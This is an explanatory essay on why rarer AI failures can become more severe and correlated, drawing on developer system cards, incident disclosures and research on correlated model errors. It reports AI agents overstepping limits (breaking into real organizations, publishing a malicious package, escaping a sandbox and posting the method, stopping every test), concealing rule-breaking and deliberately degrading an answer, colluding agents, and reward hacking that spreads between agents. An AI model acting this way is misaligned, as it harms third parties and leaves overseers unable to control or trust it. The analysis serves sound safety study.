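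A company might use an agent to pay its invoices. At first the agent gets one payment in a hundred wrong, so a clerk approves every payment and the agent can send only small sums. After a year with few errors, the clerk's checking starts to look like a waste of time, so the company lets the agent pay small invoices without approval, then larger ones. It also gives the agent access to the main account and leaves it running overnight to deal with suppliers abroad. Each of these decisions is reasonable given the agent's record. But a mistake that would once have cost forty dollars, and only if the clerk missed it, can now empty the main account overnight.

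This can happen even to a company that watches its losses. Suppose the company accepts a hypothetical average loss of $10 per task and always gives the agent the largest task that stays within this limit. If the agent makes an error, the company loses the whole sum at stake.

| | Errors per task | Sum at stake | Average loss per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older agent | 1% | $1,000 | $10 |
| Newer agent | 0.01% | $100,000 | $10 |

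The newer agent makes errors a hundredth as often, and the average loss per task has not changed. But if a single loss of more than $50,000 would bankrupt the company, any mistake by the newer agent would bankrupt it, which no single mistake by the older agent could do. The rate of catastrophic failures has then risen from zero to one in 10,000 tasks. At 10,000 tasks a year, the chance of at least one such failure in a year is about 63%.

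A company that worried about bankruptcy would cap each task at, say, $40,000. No single error could then ruin it, and the average loss would fall to $4. So better reliability does not have to lead to higher stakes. Whoever sets the limits decides how much larger tasks become as reliability improves, and that person may not bear the loss. If the agent's mistake would bankrupt a supplier instead, the company has less reason to limit the size of tasks.

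*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026), a study of how insurers might cover AI agents, cites an estimate that the length of the tasks agents can finish without help doubles roughly every four months. It also reports that businesses' spending on the most advanced models more than tripled in 2025. But it cites a survey in which about 60% of business leaders said they had deliberately slowed their adoption of AI for fear of errors. None of these figures measures how much more access people grant as a system gets more reliable, or how many more actions they approve without reading them, and the argument depends heavily on both. The best account of this behavior comes from a single developer describing its own staff.

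### The best-aligned model with the greatest risk

In April 2026 Anthropic announced that it would not make Claude Mythos Preview generally available, mainly because the model was so good at breaking into computer systems. It gave a limited group of partners access for defensive security work. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), which reports the company's tests of the model, describes it as the best aligned that Anthropic had released and probably also the one with the greatest alignment-related risk.

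Anthropic compares two mountain guides to explain how both can be true. A careful, experienced guide may put clients in more danger than a careless novice, because people hire the expert for harder climbs and the expert can take them to the most dangerous parts of the mountain. The added difficulty can outweigh the guide's caution. The comparison shows only that this is possible, since the result depends on how much harder the climbs get.

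Anthropic gives three reasons to think the difficulty has grown for AI. More capable models can do more harm when they act wrongly, which raises severity. They often use complex tools in ways an ordinary user would not think of, which lowers the probability that a casual observer will detect a problem. They also do more useful work when left alone, so users have an incentive to give them more access and watch them less, which raises exposure.

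Mythos Preview was much more capable than the previous model, Claude Opus 4.6. Opus 4.6 had turned known flaws in the Firefox browser into working attacks only twice in several hundred attempts, whereas Mythos Preview did so reliably. Outside testers found that Mythos Preview could complete a simulated attack on a corporate network that would take an expert more than ten hours, which no other leading model had done. However, the simulated networks lacked active defenders, and the model failed in a simulation of industrial control systems.

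Its behavior in tests had improved over the same period. People trying to get it to help with misuse succeeded less than half as often as with Opus 4.6, and measures of deception also fell by more than half. Much like the invoice company, Anthropic's staff saw how reliable the model was and came to use it widely, often with more access and less frequent human involvement than they had given earlier models. In its separate risk assessment, Anthropic adds that Mythos Preview had the opportunity to take most of the harmful actions the company was worried about, so limited access could not by itself rule them out.

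### Rare failures at high volume

Anthropic ran an automated monitor over records of the model's work inside the company. The rates below come mostly from versions before the final one.

| Behavior | How often Anthropic found it |
|---|---|
| Trying to get around a restriction to finish a task | Less than 1 in 10,000 responses |
| Starting a helper agent with looser permissions than the user probably intended | Less than 1 in 10,000 responses |
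| Knowingly breaking a rule and then trying to conceal it | Less than 1 in 100,000 interactions |
| Clearly dishonest acts | Less than 1 in 500,000 responses |
| Putting confidential data on pages that outsiders could open | Less than 1 in 500,000 responses |

These rates are very low, and reassuring for any one user, but the company as a whole still had a few dozen significant incidents. When a researcher asked the model to stop one test on a shared server, it stopped every similar test running at the company, despite specific warnings to be careful. In another case, it published an employee's internal technical material on a public website. During a safety exercise, a simulated user told the model to break out of a closed computer and send a message to the researcher in charge. It did so, then posted details of its method on several obscure but public web pages without being asked.

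The 1-in-100,000 concealment cases are odder. In one case, the model came across the exact answer to an estimation problem by a method the rules prohibited. It worked on the problem anyway and noted in its written reasoning that its final answer should not look too accurate. Anthropic is fairly confident that behavior like this came from trying to finish the assigned task by unwanted means, not from a hidden goal.

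None of these incidents was a catastrophe. According to Anthropic, even the early versions of the model that caused the worst ones were less prone to unwanted actions than Opus 4.6, and they scored as lower risk on every test that isolated a model's inclinations. The company attributes the danger to greater capability and the new uses it made possible. It concludes that reckless acts had become rarer than ever but tended to have more dramatic consequences.

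That is close to a direct observation of the pattern, but it has weaknesses. It rests on only a few dozen incidents, and comparing the severity of two models' accidents requires a common scale of harm. Anthropic had also improved its monitoring since Opus 4.6, so it may have caught a larger share of the newer model's incidents. Nearly all the significant incidents, and all the most severe ones, came from earlier versions of the newer model, and after changes in training Anthropic found no clear case of concealment in the final version. The final version still took reckless shortcuts when less was at stake, and Anthropic urged its partners not to use it where such actions could cause harm that is hard to reverse.

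### What a day of testing missed

Anthropic had suspected that the model might be dangerous inside the company's systems, so it gave the first version only to a small testing group for 24 hours before letting employees use it as an agent. A team from several departments ran about a dozen kinds of test in parallel. For example, they replayed a week of real requests from Anthropic's programmers and tried to persuade the model to steal its own weights (the learned numbers that make it work), which it refused to do even under pressure.

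The team found no sign of a consistent harmful goal and recommended going ahead, and internal use began on February 24, 2026. The tests revealed some early warnings, such as the model's tendency to report steps it had not carried out. But they missed the most concerning behavior, which Anthropic discovered only by monitoring the model in everyday use.

In a later review, Anthropic gave several explanations. Its automated tester had trouble simulating the very long working sessions in which the worst behavior occurred. That behavior was also rare, so finding it required many sessions. Only a small group used the model, which limited the variety of requests it received. The team had only a day, so it concentrated on blatant problems. Anthropic also found signs, in about 29% of transcripts from its main behavioral tests, that the model privately considered that it might be in a test, a problem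 that more time might not have solved.

By the rule of three, ruling out a behavior that occurs once in 100,000 sessions would have taken about 300,000 sessions without it. Testing gets harder as models improve, because rarer failures require more sessions and larger tasks make each session longer. If the failure rate halves while the typical task doubles in length, showing the new rate takes four times as much testing. Anthropic still judged the 24-hour test worthwhile and planned to repeat it for later models.

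### Four intrusions into real systems

Three months after the system card, Anthropic disclosed more serious incidents. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 30, 2026) reported that Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organizations during tests of the models' hacking ability. Anthropic found a fourth case in August and published an assessment of all four in September.

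The tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model must find a secret piece of text on a target machine. According to the instructions, the model had no internet access, but a mistake in setting up the environment gave it access. As is usual in such tests, Anthropic had left off the safeguards that block hacking in its products. The models worked for 10 to 34 hours per run without human intervention.

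In the most worrying case, Claude Mythos 5, a successor to Mythos Preview, published a malicious package on PyPI, the public library from which most Python software comes. Fifteen outside systems installed the package, and the model used login details from one of them to enter a real security company's database. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a company that happened to share its name with the fictional target, copied user data in bulk and deleted records. An internal research model broke into one outside system and stopped after it identified the system as real. When Anthropic reran that model from several points in the transcript, it usually continued, so the original stop may have been luck. In the fourth case, an early version of Opus 4.6 attacked outside systems after it had tried and failed to abandon its task.

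Anthropic first described these as mainly operational failures, because the models kept stating that they were in a simulation. By September it no longer took those statements at face value. It found that the models had interpreted the evidence in whatever way let them continue and had been reckless about possible harm. Making it clearer to Mythos 5 that the internet was real hardly changed its behavior, and it stopped only when the evidence became unmistakable. Neither of the two affected organizations that Anthropic had reached by late July had noticed the intrusion, according to the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports on AI failures.

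The company says it had no warning from its pre-release audits of misalignment this severe. Those audits had never included a hacking exercise with no permitted solution and mixed signals about whether the environment was real.

These incidents support only part of the mountain-guide argument. They show that capable agents on long unsupervised runs can do more damage than a chatbot's wrong answer could. But one of the four models was an early version of Opus 4.6, which was far less capable than Mythos 5. Anthropic also later found in tests that Mythos 5 behaved unusually badly for its generation, so its case does not show a better-aligned model becoming more dangerous.

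The Mythos 5 case shows how little an average score can reveal. Anthropic trained two versions of the model, but only one practiced on tasks designed to teach it to respect boundaries, including impossible tasks where the only rewarded response was to give up. The version trained without them scored slightly worse on alignment tests, but the difference was within the variation Anthropic had seen between training runs, and employees found that version much more pleasant to use. Anthropic released it, and now considers dropping those tasks a mistake that probably contributed to the model's unusual misalignment.

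### Why four in 481 million is a poor measure of risk

Anthropic found the first three incidents by having AI agents search about 141,000 transcripts of hacking tests in which a model might have reached the internet. That search missed a set of transcripts that included the fourth incident. The company then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts from tests, training and other internal work. An initial pass flagged 9.2 million for signs of internet access. Claude reviewed those and found the same four incidents and no others as severe.

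Four in 481 million sounds like an extremely safe record. But the answer depends almost entirely on what counts as an opportunity for an intrusion:

| Denominator | Incidents | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| All transcripts in the wider scan | 4 in 481 million | 1 in 120 million |
| Transcripts with signs of internet access | 4 in 9.2 million | 1 in 2.3 million |
| Hacking tests in the first scan | 3 in 141,000 | 1 in 47,000 |

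In most of the 481 million transcripts, the model presumably had no instruction to attack anything and no way to reach an outside system. Including them makes the rate tiny, but that rate doesn't measure how a model behaves when it can attack an outside system. Estimating that requires the number of runs in which a model had a hacking task, an open connection and no safeguards. Even the set of 141,000 transcripts is too broad, because Anthropic chose them as cases where internet access was possible, and many runs may never have had it.

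The number of incidents is uncertain too. The wider scan found all four known cases, but a scan that catches only 47% of such cases would still do so about 5% of the time, even on the generous assumption that the known cases are a random sample of all cases. The total also leaves out an incident that the UK's AI Security Institute reported from its own tests of Mythos 5. The four cases are also not independent, since they all happened in exercises built by the same outside company. There might have been none if that company had configured its environments correctly, or dozens if it had run ten times as many exercises with the same mistake.

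A count also gives every incident the same weight. The malicious package on PyPI was available for less than an hour, and fifteen systems installed it. An insurer can't tell from the count of four how much worse the next case might be, because that depends on what the model can reach and how skilled it is by then.

The scan is still useful evidence about ordinary training and testing. If models had routinely broken into outside systems, a search that large would very probably have found many more cases.

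### When many agents share a failure

Anthropic had begun its search because OpenAI disclosed an intrusion by its own agents. In July 2026, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on a hacking test, each meant to work in isolation. METR, an organization that studies risks from advanced AI, found in its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that roughly 1,200 of them discovered a way to exchange messages. About 700 of these then took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible because of flaws in the test, and they seem to have attacked mainly to find out how the test was scored.

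Much of the additional harm here came from many agents working together, whereas in the mountain-guide argument a single model becomes more dangerous because it is more skilled. METR found that the agents reached milestones none could have reached alone by sharing their discoveries, and that some risked failing their own task to gather information for the others. A failure rate per agent would not capture this, because 700 agents working on one attack can do something that 700 agents failing separately could not. METR's investigators spent six days at OpenAI and had to rely on often unreliable AI agents for much of the reading, so details of the count may change.

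### Incidents and use across the industry

Anthropic and OpenAI describe a few models, while the insurance study by Trout and colleagues is the most direct attempt to compare failures with use across the whole field. They wanted a measure like deaths per mile driven, so they built one index of AI incidents and another of AI use, both starting in 2023. The incident index combines public reports of failures, lawsuits, and the violation counts that OpenAI and Anthropic report. The use index combines numbers of users and messages, the volume of text that models process, and business spending.

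From 2023 to 2025, incidents grew by about 100% a year and use by about 350% a year. Over the two years, incidents rose 3.8-fold and use about 19-fold, so incidents per unit of use fell by about 80%. If the share of incidents that do severe harm had stayed the same, severe incidents would have nearly quadrupled as well. For their number to stay level, that share would have had to fall to about a quarter of what it was.

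The size of the improvement depends on the data:

| Incidents | Use | Growth in incidents | Growth in use | Fall in the ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Combined index | Combined index | 3.8-fold | 19-fold | 80% |
| Public reports | Business spending | About 2-fold | 25-fold | 91% |
| Lawsuits | Business spending | About 3-fold | 25-fold | 88% |
| OpenAI's moderation figures | ChatGPT messages | 5.1-fold | 5.8-fold | 12.5% |

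The last row covers only 2024 to 2025, but it is the only one that compares a company's incidents with the use of its own product, and it shows hardly any improvement. OpenAI's figures could hide a larger improvement in ChatGPT's safety, because they include harmful content that the company caught and removed, and so rise when the company searches harder. Public reports can have the opposite bias. Journalists may stop covering AI's smaller mistakes as it becomes routine, and the ratio of incidents to use would then fall even if the systems had not improved.

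Trout and colleagues acknowledge most of this. They have three annual data points, several of their sources lack figures for 2023, and their incident index mixes accidents, attempted misuse and unproven legal claims. When they removed one or two sources at a time, the ratio still fell in 44 of 45 versions, so it is unlikely that any one source produced the trend. But this test does not address a bias that most of the sources share, such as companies not disclosing their failures.

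There is less evidence that the worst incidents are getting worse, and it consists mainly of a few well-known cases. In 2022 Air Canada's chatbot invented a refund policy, and the airline had to honor it. In 2025 a Minnesota solar company sued Google over false statements in its AI search results, which the company blamed for losing contracts worth tens of millions of dollars. Families have since brought a growing number of wrongful death suits against AI companies.

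Record losses should increase somewhat just because the number of incidents has grown. If a loss ten times as large is always a tenth as likely, then 3.8 times as many incidents make the typical largest loss 3.8 times as large, even though no single incident has become more dangerous. The increase from a refund to tens of millions of dollars is far bigger than that, but it comes from a handful of cases that reached the courts and the news, and some of the later sums are only what the plaintiffs allege. The cases are therefore suggestive evidence at best that each failure is now more likely to be severe. Larger losses are still a problem, whatever their cause, for a company deciding how much money to hold in reserve.

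Some of the study's contributors also have a commercial interest in its conclusion. The lead author works at the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which carried out the incident analysis, and others work for insurers and brokers such as QBE, Generali and Aon. A technology that has become dependable enough to insure but might still cause enormous losses is close to ideal for selling insurance. The contributors also include academics and employees of OpenAI and Anthropic, and not all of them endorse every claim.

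The history of anesthesia shows that a falling failure rate need not come with rising severity. About one patient in 10,000 died from anesthesia in the 1970s, and about one in 100,000 by the 1990s. Over the same period, death and permanent brain damage fell from 56% of malpractice claims against American anesthesiologists to 32%. Doctors and insurers had pooled their records of claims and used them to work out safer practices.

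### Better training and stronger safeguards

AI developers can also work on the worst failures directly, and there are signs of success. After the four intrusions, Anthropic built simulated versions of the hacking test in which the only solution lay outside the permitted area. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of 150 runs. The rate was 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1, both newer models. In tests that could only be completed by probing or breaking the boundary of a closed environment, Mythos 5 tried to cross it in 59% of runs, Opus 5 in 15%, and Mythos 5.1 in none.

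The comparison with Mythos 5 makes the newer models look somewhat better than they should, because Mythos 5 was so much worse than its contemporaries. In the simulated hacking test, the older and less capable Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 took severely harmful actions in 21% and 22% of runs, fewer than either of the newest models. Anthropic warns against using the test to rank models closely. The program that ran it was trying to provoke bad behavior, and every time a model did something severely harmful, it had first correctly stated that the situation was fake in some way. So nobody knows how these percentages translate to real use. Taken at face value, a drop from 82% to about 32% reduces harm in this situation by a factor of about 2.6. An equal increase in how often the situation arises, or in the damage each case does, would cancel the gain.

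Two other experiments give better grounds for optimism because they separate the effects of training from those of capability. In the first, Anthropic continued training a partly trained version of Mythos 5 with more of the tasks that teach boundaries. The resulting model averaged about 2.8 on a scale from 1 to 10, where higher scores mean more distorted reasoning about evidence and rules, compared with 4.1 for the released Mythos 5. In the second, Anthropic simulated a simplified version of the Hugging Face attack. Claude Opus 4.8 never carried it out, but a variant that Anthropic had deliberately trained on tasks it could cheat at did so in 38% of runs. Severe misbehavior therefore doesn't automatically follow from capability, and better training can reduce it.

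Another reply is that the four intrusions needed unusual conditions. Someone had left the internet connection open by mistake, and Anthropic had turned its product safeguards off. The company thinks such behavior is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody is telling the model to carry out an attack. It ran the first three transcripts through the anti-hacking filters on its public models and found that the filters would have blocked all three. A more general filter for risky actions by its coding agent would have stopped two.

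This reply is right about most customers, but the conditions are less unusual than they sound. In the incident at the UK's AI Security Institute, the testers had given Mythos 5 internet access on purpose. Developers also have to turn safeguards off to find out what a model can do, and some outside partners work with Mythos 5 without the hacking filters. Anthropic admits in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had relied largely on one layer of protection, the correct setup of the test environment. It had seen in April that its exposure was growing faster than its defenses, and had moved about 150 engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, but it overlooked tests in that effort, especially those run by outside companies. Even if the rate of human error stays constant, more tests will be set up wrongly as testing expands.

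Anthropic has since added monitors that stop a model when it probes its surroundings too aggressively or unexpectedly gets online. It also requires its partners to check that the environment is sealed before each test. These measures cap how much harm a failure can do even if the model behaves no better, much as the $40,000 limit does for the invoice company.

Anthropic expects that a much more capable model that behaved like Mythos Preview would be riskier, and concludes that protections must improve faster just to keep risk at its current level. There are still few outside checks. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied only on the company's internal report. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covers the danger of AI speeding up AI research,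 drew on extensive private data. METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the models the company had in mid-July were low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

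## Failures that occur together

You cannot tell from an average error rate whether failures happen at different times or all at once. Suppose that 1,000 ambulance services use the same AI system to dispatch vehicles, and that it fails at each service on 1% of days. If the failures are independent, about ten services have a failure on a typical day. More than thirty would fail on the same day less than once in 10,000 years, and a day on which all 1,000 fail is practically impossible. If every failure instead comes from one shared cause, such as a faulty update from the developer, the average is still ten failures a day, but nothing goes wrong on 99 days out of 100 and all 1,000 services fail together on the remaining day.

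Neighboring services can cover for ten services that fail, but nothing can cover for a thousand. So a failure that is mild by itself can be part of a catastrophe if enough others happen on the same day.

A shared cause also makes a system look safer in a short trial. Over 30 days, independent failures would produce about 300 incidents, but with a shared cause there is a 74% chance of seeing none. An auditor might then count 30,000 service-days without a failure (1,000 services for 30 days), apply the rule of three, and conclude that the daily failure rate is below 1 in 10,000, when it is 1 in 100. The auditor has only 30 independent observations, which support an upper bound of about 10%.

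### The beta factor

A *common-cause failure* occurs when a single event disables several parts at once. It is a particular concern in nuclear engineering because reactors rely on spare equipment. If a worn bearing stops one of a reactor's three cooling pumps, the other two can keep running, but a flood can stop all three.

The *beta-factor model*, which nuclear engineers have used since the 1970s, splits each part's failures into two kinds. If a part fails with probability *p*, a fraction *β* of that comes from causes that disable every part in the group, and the rest is independent. For two pumps:

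> chance that both fail = ((1 − *β*) × *p*)² + *β* × *p*

If *p* is 1% and *β* is 10%, the chance that both pumps fail is about 0.108%, about eleven times the 0.01% that independence would give. Adding a third pump lowers the chance that all fail only to about 0.1%, because spare pumps don't protect against the shared causes.

The same model shows how an error rate can fall while the risk of a total failure stays where it was. Suppose that *β* is 10% for the ambulance services, and that the developer then removes nine-tenths of the independent failures and none of the shared ones:

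| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Independent failures at each service | 0.9% of days | 0.09% of days |
| Shared failures | 0.1% of days | 0.1% of days |
| **Failure rate at each service** | 1% | 0.19% |
| *β* | 10% | 53% |
| **Days on which all 1,000 fail** | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 |

Every service improves more than fivefold, but they still all fail on the same day about once every three years. The model is crude, since many real causes disable only some parts. Estimating *β* also requires records of joint failures, which are scarce when the equipment is good.

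### Twenty-seven programs and one million tests

Spare parts work well against wear because two pumps rarely wear out on the same day. *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* points out that spare software may not work equally well, because software fails through design faults. Identical copies of a program contain identical faults. Some computer scientists therefore proposed *N-version programming*, in which separate teams write the same program and the system uses the majority output. The hope of very high reliability depended on the programs failing independently.

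*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) reports the best-known test of whether separately written programs fail independently. Twenty-seven students at two universities each wrote a program to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. Each program had to pass 200 random tests, and then all 27 ran on the same million inputs. Six never failed, and the worst was right more than 99% of the time. Yet two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, about ten times the 126 that independence would imply, and on two of those inputs eight programs failed.

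Each shared fault that Knight and Leveson had analyzed appeared in programs from both universities, so classmates probably didn't cause them by talking to each other. In one case, more than one student overlooked one of the ways three points can form a straight line. About half of all faults appeared in two or more programs. Knight and Leveson suggested that ordinary testing may catch slips that only one person makes but miss misconceptions that many share. If so, testing would lower the failure rate and raise *β*, as in the table above.

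Algirdas Avizienis, a leading advocate of N-version programming, and several former students criticized the experiment for a casual programming process and inadequate testing. They said that their own, stricter study had found only one identical pair among 82 faults. Knight and Leveson replied in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that a vote goes wrong when programs fail on the same input, whether or not their faults are identical, and that the rival study had not tested for independence. A NASA-led team that included one of the critics later examined 20 programs written by methods close to the critics' own, and it also rejected the hypothesis that the programs failed independently.

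Voting still helped in the 1986 experiment. The average program failed on 700 inputs per million, and the average group of three failed on 40 per million. If the programs had failed independently, the average group would have failed on about 1 per million.

*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment by giving AI coding agents the same task, which produced 48 programs that passed the entry tests. Two or more programs failed together on 429 of a million inputs, when about 115 would be expected if the programs failed independently. These shared failures often occurred where the specification was hard or ambiguous. Majority voting among three programs cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131. But that average combines 11,844 groups of three that never failed with 5,452 that failed about 416 times each, slightly more than the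 average single program. A group picked at random therefore has roughly a one-in-three chance of being one where voting achieved little.

### Whether better models make the same mistakes

Anyone who uses several language models as a safeguard relies on them to make different mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. Models from the same company agreed more often, but so did pairs of accurate models from different companies.

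In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) also found that more capable models made more similar mistakes. They compared each of the 130 models only with models of similar ability from other developers, and allowed for the agreement that two accurate models would reach by chance.

Both studies used multiple-choice questions, where every model can pick the same tempting wrong option. Later work on other tasks has had mixed results. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reported an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. But *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026), which used 62 tasks, reported a correlation of only 0.12 between the errors of the two best performers, which were versions of Claude and Gemini.

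More similar mistakes do not have to mean more joint failures, because better models also make fewer mistakes. If two models each err at rate *p*, and their errors have correlation *ρ*, then:

> chance that both are wrong = *p*² + *ρ* × *p* × (1 − *p*)

In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) measured both quantities for models that judge which of two answers is better. The last three rows below apply the formula to the paper's averages.

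| | Five small open models | GPT, Claude and Grok |
|---|---|---|
| Errors per judge | 34% | 8% |
| Correlation between two judges' errors | 0.20 | 0.56 |
| Both wrong, if errors were independent | 11.6% | 0.6% |
| **Both wrong, given the correlation** | 16% | 5% |
| Share of one judge's errors that another also makes | 47% | 60% |

The stronger judges are wrong together about a third as often as the weaker ones. If the judges' errors were independent, the stronger ones would be wrong together only an eighteenth as often.

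### Models that grade models

The table's last row matters for observed error rates because developers often use one model to grade another's work. A judge that relies on its own answers will accept any wrong answer it would have given. By these figures, one strong judge would miss about 60% of another's errors. Human reviewers also miss errors, though not necessarily the same ones.

An AI judge can distort comparisons between models when it shares some of their mistakes. Goel and colleagues report that a large model from the Qwen family judged a smaller Qwen model to be right 71% of the time and a Llama model 67%. On multiple-choice versions of the questions, which need no judge, the Llama model scored 51% and the small Qwen model 41%. If models' mistakes are becoming more alike, the error rate measured by an AI judge may fall partly because the judge shares more of the mistakes. A judge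 that can run the code or look up the answer is much less exposed to this problem.

Adding judges helps less than one might expect. Hossain and colleagues use a standard formula for how many independent judges a group of *n* is worth:

> *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1) × *ρ*)

The main group of ten open-model judges gives about as much statistical precision as 3.5 independent judges, and the three strong judges give as much as 1.4. Even an unlimited number of judges with the strong judges' correlation of 0.56 would be equivalent to only 1.8 independent judges. The formula behind these figures does not predict how often a majority vote is right.

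Correlations between pairs of systems do not determine how often a whole group fails together. Suppose three systems each fail on half of all days, and every pair fails together on a quarter of days. With those same pairwise figures, all three might fail together on a quarter of days, on an eighth, or never. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026), all 67 models tested got the same 17 of 330 mathematics problems wrong, or 5.2%. A standard calculation from the pairwise correlations predicted 2.1%. Seventeen problems is a small sample, and a mistake in the answer key would also look like a problem that every model got wrong.

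### Many customers, few providers

Shared mistakes matter more when most users depend on the same few companies. Trout and colleagues cite an estimate that three providers of foundation models (large general-purpose models that other companies build products on) account for over 80% of deployments. Of 1,000 deployments, at least 267 would depend on the largest provider. A faulty update there could affect all of them on the same day, though customers who use different versions of a model or add their own safeguards may be unaffected. Concentration also makes repair easier, because the provider can fix the fault for everyone at once.

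Using more providers would protect customers against one company's outage or bad update, but it would protect them less against mistakes that most models share, as Kim and colleagues found in a simulation of hiring. Each of 20 firms used a randomly chosen model to rank applicants for the same job and interviewed the top quarter, so every firm rejected 75% of applicants whichever model it used. When language models did the ranking, about 20% of applicants received no interview from any firm, compared with about 0.3% if the firms had chosen independently.

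### Scattered errors

There is also evidence that AI failures may often be too erratic to coincide. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, ran models repeatedly on the same tasks and split their errors into two parts:

> error = bias² + variance

*Bias* is how far a model's average answer is from the right one, and *variance* is how much its answers scatter around their own average. Suppose the right answer is 100. A model that always answers 110 has a bias of 10 and no variance. One that answers 90 half the time and 110 the other half has no bias and a variance of 100. Both have an average squared error of 100.

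If 1,000 companies each ask the biased model once, every company overestimates by 10, and the total of their estimates is 10,000 too high. If they use the erratic model instead, the overestimates and underestimates mostly cancel, and the total is typically off by about 316.

Hägele and colleagues found that the longer models spent reasoning or acting, the larger the share of their error that came from variance. This held for all the models and tasks they tested, including science questions, programming and safety evaluations. The effect of model size was inconsistent. They concluded that future failures may look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. If so, a thousand copies of a model would be less likely to all do the same harmful thing.

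Results from small models support part of this reasoning. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) found that the random part of the error was almost uncorrelated between separate runs. But the average errors of different models on the same question were correlated at 0.64 to 0.83, depending on the method. Random error tends to cancel out across runs, but much of the bias is common to many models.

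The conclusions drawn from *The Hot Mess of AI* attracted strong criticism. In *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, RobertM objected that the share of error due to variance is a poor measure of danger, since it can be high even in a model that almost never errs. RobertM also argued that larger models were at least as consistent as smaller ones in most of the experiments. Sohl-Dickstein, one of the paper's researchers, conceded that the accompanying blog post was sloppy and revised it, but defended the finding about longer tasks. *Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* questions what that finding shows about models, because some problems may allow a wider range of answers when the reasoning is long.

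The objection about shares matters most for joint failures. Suppose a short task has an error of 10, 60% of it variance, and a long task has an error of 40, 80% of it variance. The rest is squared bias, which doubles from 4 to 8 even though variance makes up a larger share of the error. Repeating a task with the same model also can't measure how often an outage or a bad update will affect every user.

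Kinne (2026) adds in *The Blind Spot in AI Safety* that the method works only where someone already knows the right answer, so it can miss a model whose answers stay consistent while drifting from the facts. Kinne founded a company that sells a way to detect such drift.

### Failures that spread

Even erratic failures can cluster if agents copy one another. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave AI agents programming problems with one faulty test that correct code would fail. The instructions forbade writing code just to satisfy a test, and agents could report the fault instead. Of the agents working alone, 7% cheated. In teams with a shared record, 94% of agents who saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted also cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work.

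Vaid then built networks of 256 agents, placed one persistent cheater in each, and let every agent see the work of six neighbors. None of the work was labeled as accepted. Where honest agents stayed silent, cheating on the first problem rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds. Across the networks, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbor cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. Some of that gap may have arisen because certain problems tempted every agent more, so the smaller experiments, which controlled what each agent saw, are better evidence of copying.

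A developer who tested these agents one at a time would have recorded a low error rate and would have had no warning of what they would do together. Catching the cheats did not stop them from spreading. An AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them in the record also cheated.

The cheating did not carry over when the networks moved on to a second problem, where all 3,055 agents followed the rules. Warnings from honest agents also reduced cheating. In a smaller experiment, one cheater led 61 of 80 agents to cheat when nobody objected, 12 after one warning, and 2 after two. Most of the experiments, including the networks, used a single OpenAI model. In the 84 trials where Claude Opus 5.5 saw an accepted cheat, it reported the faulty test every time.

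## Errors that reviewers miss

The AI reviewer in Vaid's experiments caught nearly every cheat. People who check the work of a reliable AI system may catch a much smaller share of its errors, because they check less often and less carefully when errors are rare. The errors that remain after a system improves can also be harder to recognize.

Suppose that a new version of a system makes half as many errors as the old one, while the share that people notice falls from 80% to 20%:

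| | Old version | New version | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors made | 1,000 | 500 | 2 times lower |
| Share that people notice | 80% | 20% | 4 times lower |
| **Errors reported** | 800 | 100 | 8 times lower |
| **Errors nobody notices** | 200 | 400 | 2 times higher |

Reported errors fall eightfold although the system has improved only twofold, and the number of unnoticed errors doubles.

Write *E* for the number of errors and *d* for the share that people notice. Unnoticed errors increase from the old version to the new one when:

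> (1 − *d*₂) / (1 − *d*₁) > *E*₁ / *E*₂

The number of unnoticed errors rises when the share that reviewers miss grows by a larger factor than the total number of errors shrinks. This happens most easily where reviewers used to be very good. If they once caught 99% of errors and now catch 97%, the share they miss has tripled, so more errors go unnoticed even if the total halves. If they caught only 20% to begin with, they were already missing 80%, and that share can grow by at most a quarter, so halving the total always leaves fewer unnoticed.

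When people review work before it takes effect, as the clerk at the invoice company did, the errors they miss both distort the statistics and do harm.

### Watching a machine that rarely fails

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) described the problem in industrial plants and aircraft. Designers automate a process because they consider the human operator unreliable, then ask the operator to watch the automatic system and take over if it fails. Bainbridge cited vigilance experiments in which even highly motivated people could not watch a display effectively for more than about half an hour if very little happened on it. Operators will therefore monitor a system poorly when it has worked acceptably for a long time.

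The obvious remedies also have problems. A manager can require operators to keep a log, but people can write down numbers without taking them in. An alarm can monitor the system instead, but then someone has to notice when the alarm breaks. Automatic controls can also hide a growing fault by compensating for it until it is too large to control.

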